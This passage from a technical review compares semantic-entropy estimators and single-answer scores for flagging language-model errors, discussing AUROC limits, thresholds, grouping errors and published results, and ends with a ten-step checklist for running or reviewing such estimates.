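In the simulations with 20 to 50 equally likely meanings, SENECA's typical error was little more than a third of James–Stein's. An accuracy gain of that size can still fail to improve the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

Questions with a score of zero limit the effect further. Suppose all ten answers agree, giving a score of zero, on 60% of the questions that a model gets wrong and on 90% of those it gets right. If we randomly pair a question it gets wrong with one it gets right, both scores are zero in 54% of pairs, and AUROC counts each of these as half a success. Only the wrong answer has a positive score in 36% of pairs, only the right answer does in 6%, and both do in the remaining 4%. A correction based on counts leaves the zeros at zero, so it can reorder only this 4%, and the AUROC must lie between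 0.63 and 0.67 whichever such correction the analyst uses.

Even when both scores are positive, most pairs keep their order. An exception is the pair of samples with counts (4, 3, 3) and (7, 1, 1, 1). The plain count gives them 1.09 and 0.94 nats, but Chao–Shen gives 1.11 and 1.43, which reverses their order. Such reversals raise the AUROC only if the question that moves up is more often the one the model got wrong.

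McCabe and Huang conclude from their comparison that the alternative estimators improve uncertainty estimation in language models. This conclusion is limited because, as they acknowledge, a ranking task does not strictly test entropy estimation. The AUROCs show a gain over the standard scores at flagging errors, but the evidence for SENECA's accuracy comes from the simulations and the insect data.

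### When the value itself matters

Accuracy in nats matters when a system compares the score with a fixed threshold. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) samples five answers from a small model and passes the question to a larger one if the entropy is too high. The threshold is the average entropy of the questions that the small model answered correctly in a calibration set of 15 per dataset.

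In one example the threshold is 1.343 bits, or 0.93 nats. With five answers, a split of 3 and 2 gives 0.67 nats and a split of 3, 1 and 1 gives 0.95, so the threshold flags a question when its answers have at least three different meanings. It would not carry over to ten answers, because the average estimate rises with the sample size and the same threshold would tend to flag more questions. Switching to a corrected estimator would have a similar effect, even if the AUROC stayed the same.

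Similar AUROCs can also hide differences in performance at the threshold a system will use. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) reports semantic entropy's AUROC and the share of hallucinations it detects at a fixed false-alarm rate in four settings. In two of them the AUROC was about 0.92, but at a false-alarm rate of 10%, semantic entropy detected 76% of hallucinations in one and 80% in the other. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the more useful measure for a reviewer who can handle only a limited number of false alarms.

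The value also matters when comparing models. Suppose one model has the six-meaning distribution and another has fifty equally likely meanings. Their true entropies differ by 2.48 nats, but the average count-based estimates from ten answers differ by only 1.03 nats. The comparison must use the same sample size for both models, but the estimates will still understate the difference. A larger sample or a corrected estimate reduces this error.

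### Errors that more answers cannot remove

Sampling more answers does not correct a judge that splits one meaning into several classes. McCabe and colleagues compared their DeBERTa-based grouping with hand labels. On questions where all 100 answers had the same meaning, the two agreed on 89% of pairs. If the errors were spread evenly, about six of every 100 answers would be in the wrong class. The true entropy is zero, but the estimate would be 0.23 nats if those six formed one class and 0.33 nats if each formed its own.

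When the judge makes mistakes, a larger sample can increase the error in the estimate. Suppose all answers to a question have the same meaning, but the judge wrongly puts 3% of them in classes of their own. The count-based estimate averages 0.10 nats with ten answers and 0.17 with a hundred, and the average number of classes rises from 1.3 to 4.0. Corrections for unseen meanings increase the error further, because they treat each false singleton as evidence of more meanings.

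Judges can also merge answers that should be kept separate. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (here, one list of numbers per answer), using a different threshold for each question set. On a task that involved reading handwritten cheques, one wrong digit changes the answer but barely changes its embedding. Standard semantic entropy from GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.500 on this task, which is what a constant score would get. A graded entropy computed from the same similarities, without forming classes, reached 0.774. The answers evidently differed in ways that the grouping removed, so some of the agreement that the study found on wrong answers may be an effect of its thresholds. The graded score helped much less with GPT-4.1-mini, reaching only 0.581 on the same task.

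Questions with many right answers can have high entropy even when every answer is correct. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, give the example "What is a date?", where "date" could mean a fruit, a calendar day or a romantic meeting. They propose using the share of sampled answers that a classifier judges acceptable as the score instead. In tests with ten answers from OPT models, this score was generally better than semantic entropy on two sets of questions and on predicting the next word of a text, and five answers were nearly as good as ten.

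On 50 questions that Ilia and Aziz labelled by hand, their automatic score beat semantic entropy even when humans grouped the answers by meaning. This suggests that better grouping would not have closed the gap. However, they divided each entropy by the logarithm of the number of meanings seen, so an even split between two meanings scores the same as ten answers that all differ in meaning. That probably weakened semantic entropy in the comparison. Their own score also depends on a classifier that can recognise an acceptable answer, which may be hard to build for a specialised subject.

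The remaining limit is that entropy misses mistakes a model makes consistently. In Mudgal's tests, Gemma3-1B gave the same wrong answers so consistently that its entropy stayed near zero and the system hardly ever called the larger model. Token probabilities can help detect some of these mistakes. Pawar and colleagues examined questions whose answers all fell into one class. On six of seven question sets, a token-based score was typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones, but 21% to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the set, scored below the median right answer.

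### Scores from a single answer

Several recent methods avoid repeated sampling. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compute the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each position of one answer. They take the mean and the maximum of these entropies, convert each to its percentile among token entropies from a reference set, and score the answer by the geometric mean of the two percentiles. For example, percentiles of 0.80 and 0.98 give a score of 0.89.

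They tested this Calibrated Entropy Score on ten models and eight question sets, with 500 answers for each combination. It beat probability-weighted semantic entropy in 72% of comparisons, but the difference was not significant in a test based on average ranks. The next table shows the published AUROCs for two of the models, averaged over the eight question sets. Perplexity here is a score computed from the average log-probability of the tokens in one answer.

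| Score | Answers needed | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Entropy Score | One | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| Perplexity | One | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Count-based semantic entropy | Several | 0.655 | 0.624 |
| Probability-weighted semantic entropy | Several | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Kernel language entropy | Several | 0.675 | 0.640 |

The new score is barely better than perplexity, so the main finding is that either can compete with semantic entropy with a fraction of the compute. A single answer's token probabilities show some of the alternatives the model could have generated, while sampling reveals an alternative only if it is drawn. Villani and colleagues built the reference set from the same answers they scored, but the version in the table uses no correctness labels, so the overlap probably inflated its results very little. The tests cover only short answers, and the method needs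 token probabilities.

McCabe and Huang's comparison is less favourable to single-answer methods. It included G-NLL, which scores one answer by its negative log-probability, but the three leading methods all used several samples.

Mudgal reports a much worse result for single answers from small models. Average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and question set, whether the answers were right or wrong. But in one example, a model answers "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples at temperature 0.7 give D, A, B, D and C. A model that was almost certain of "D" would not produce those samples. The token entropies may have come from altered scores or a different prompt, so this result is weak evidence against single-answer scores.

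None of these scores estimates semantic entropy. Token entropy also rises when a model splits probability between two phrasings of the same fact, and a single answer isn't enough to tell how probability is divided between meanings. But for an analyst who has log-probabilities and only wants to flag errors, perplexity is the baseline that semantic entropy has to beat.

### A checklist for running or reviewing an estimate

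1. Decide what the number is for. Five to ten answers are a reasonable start for ranking questions. Finding a meaning of probability $p$ takes about $3/p$ answers. For a value in nats, keep sampling until the estimate from the whole sample is close to the average from its two halves and few singletons remain.
2. Record the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of answers. If the number varied between questions, give the stopping rule.
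3. Name the estimator, its settings and the unit. One bit is 0.69 nats.
4. Publish the class counts for each question, such as "6, 2, 1, 1". Readers can then recompute every estimate that depends only on counts.
5. Test the code on known cases. Counts of 6, 2, 1 and 1 should give a count-based estimate of 1.09 nats, and repeated samples of ten from the six-meaning distribution should average 1.15.
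6. Check the grouping by hand on about 50 questions, counting wrong splits and wrong merges separately. Include questions on which every answer landed in one class, since wrong merges are easy to overlook there.
7. Report the share of questions with zero entropy, separately for right and wrong answers. This shows how much any correction could change the ranking.
8. Compare the score with perplexity and with the number of meanings seen, on the same questions. Give a confidence interval for the difference in AUROC.
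9. Choose any threshold on separate questions, using the same sample size and estimator as the final system. Report the share of errors caught and the share of right answers flagged.
10. Give separate results for questions with several right answers, and count the wrong answers on which all the samples agreed.
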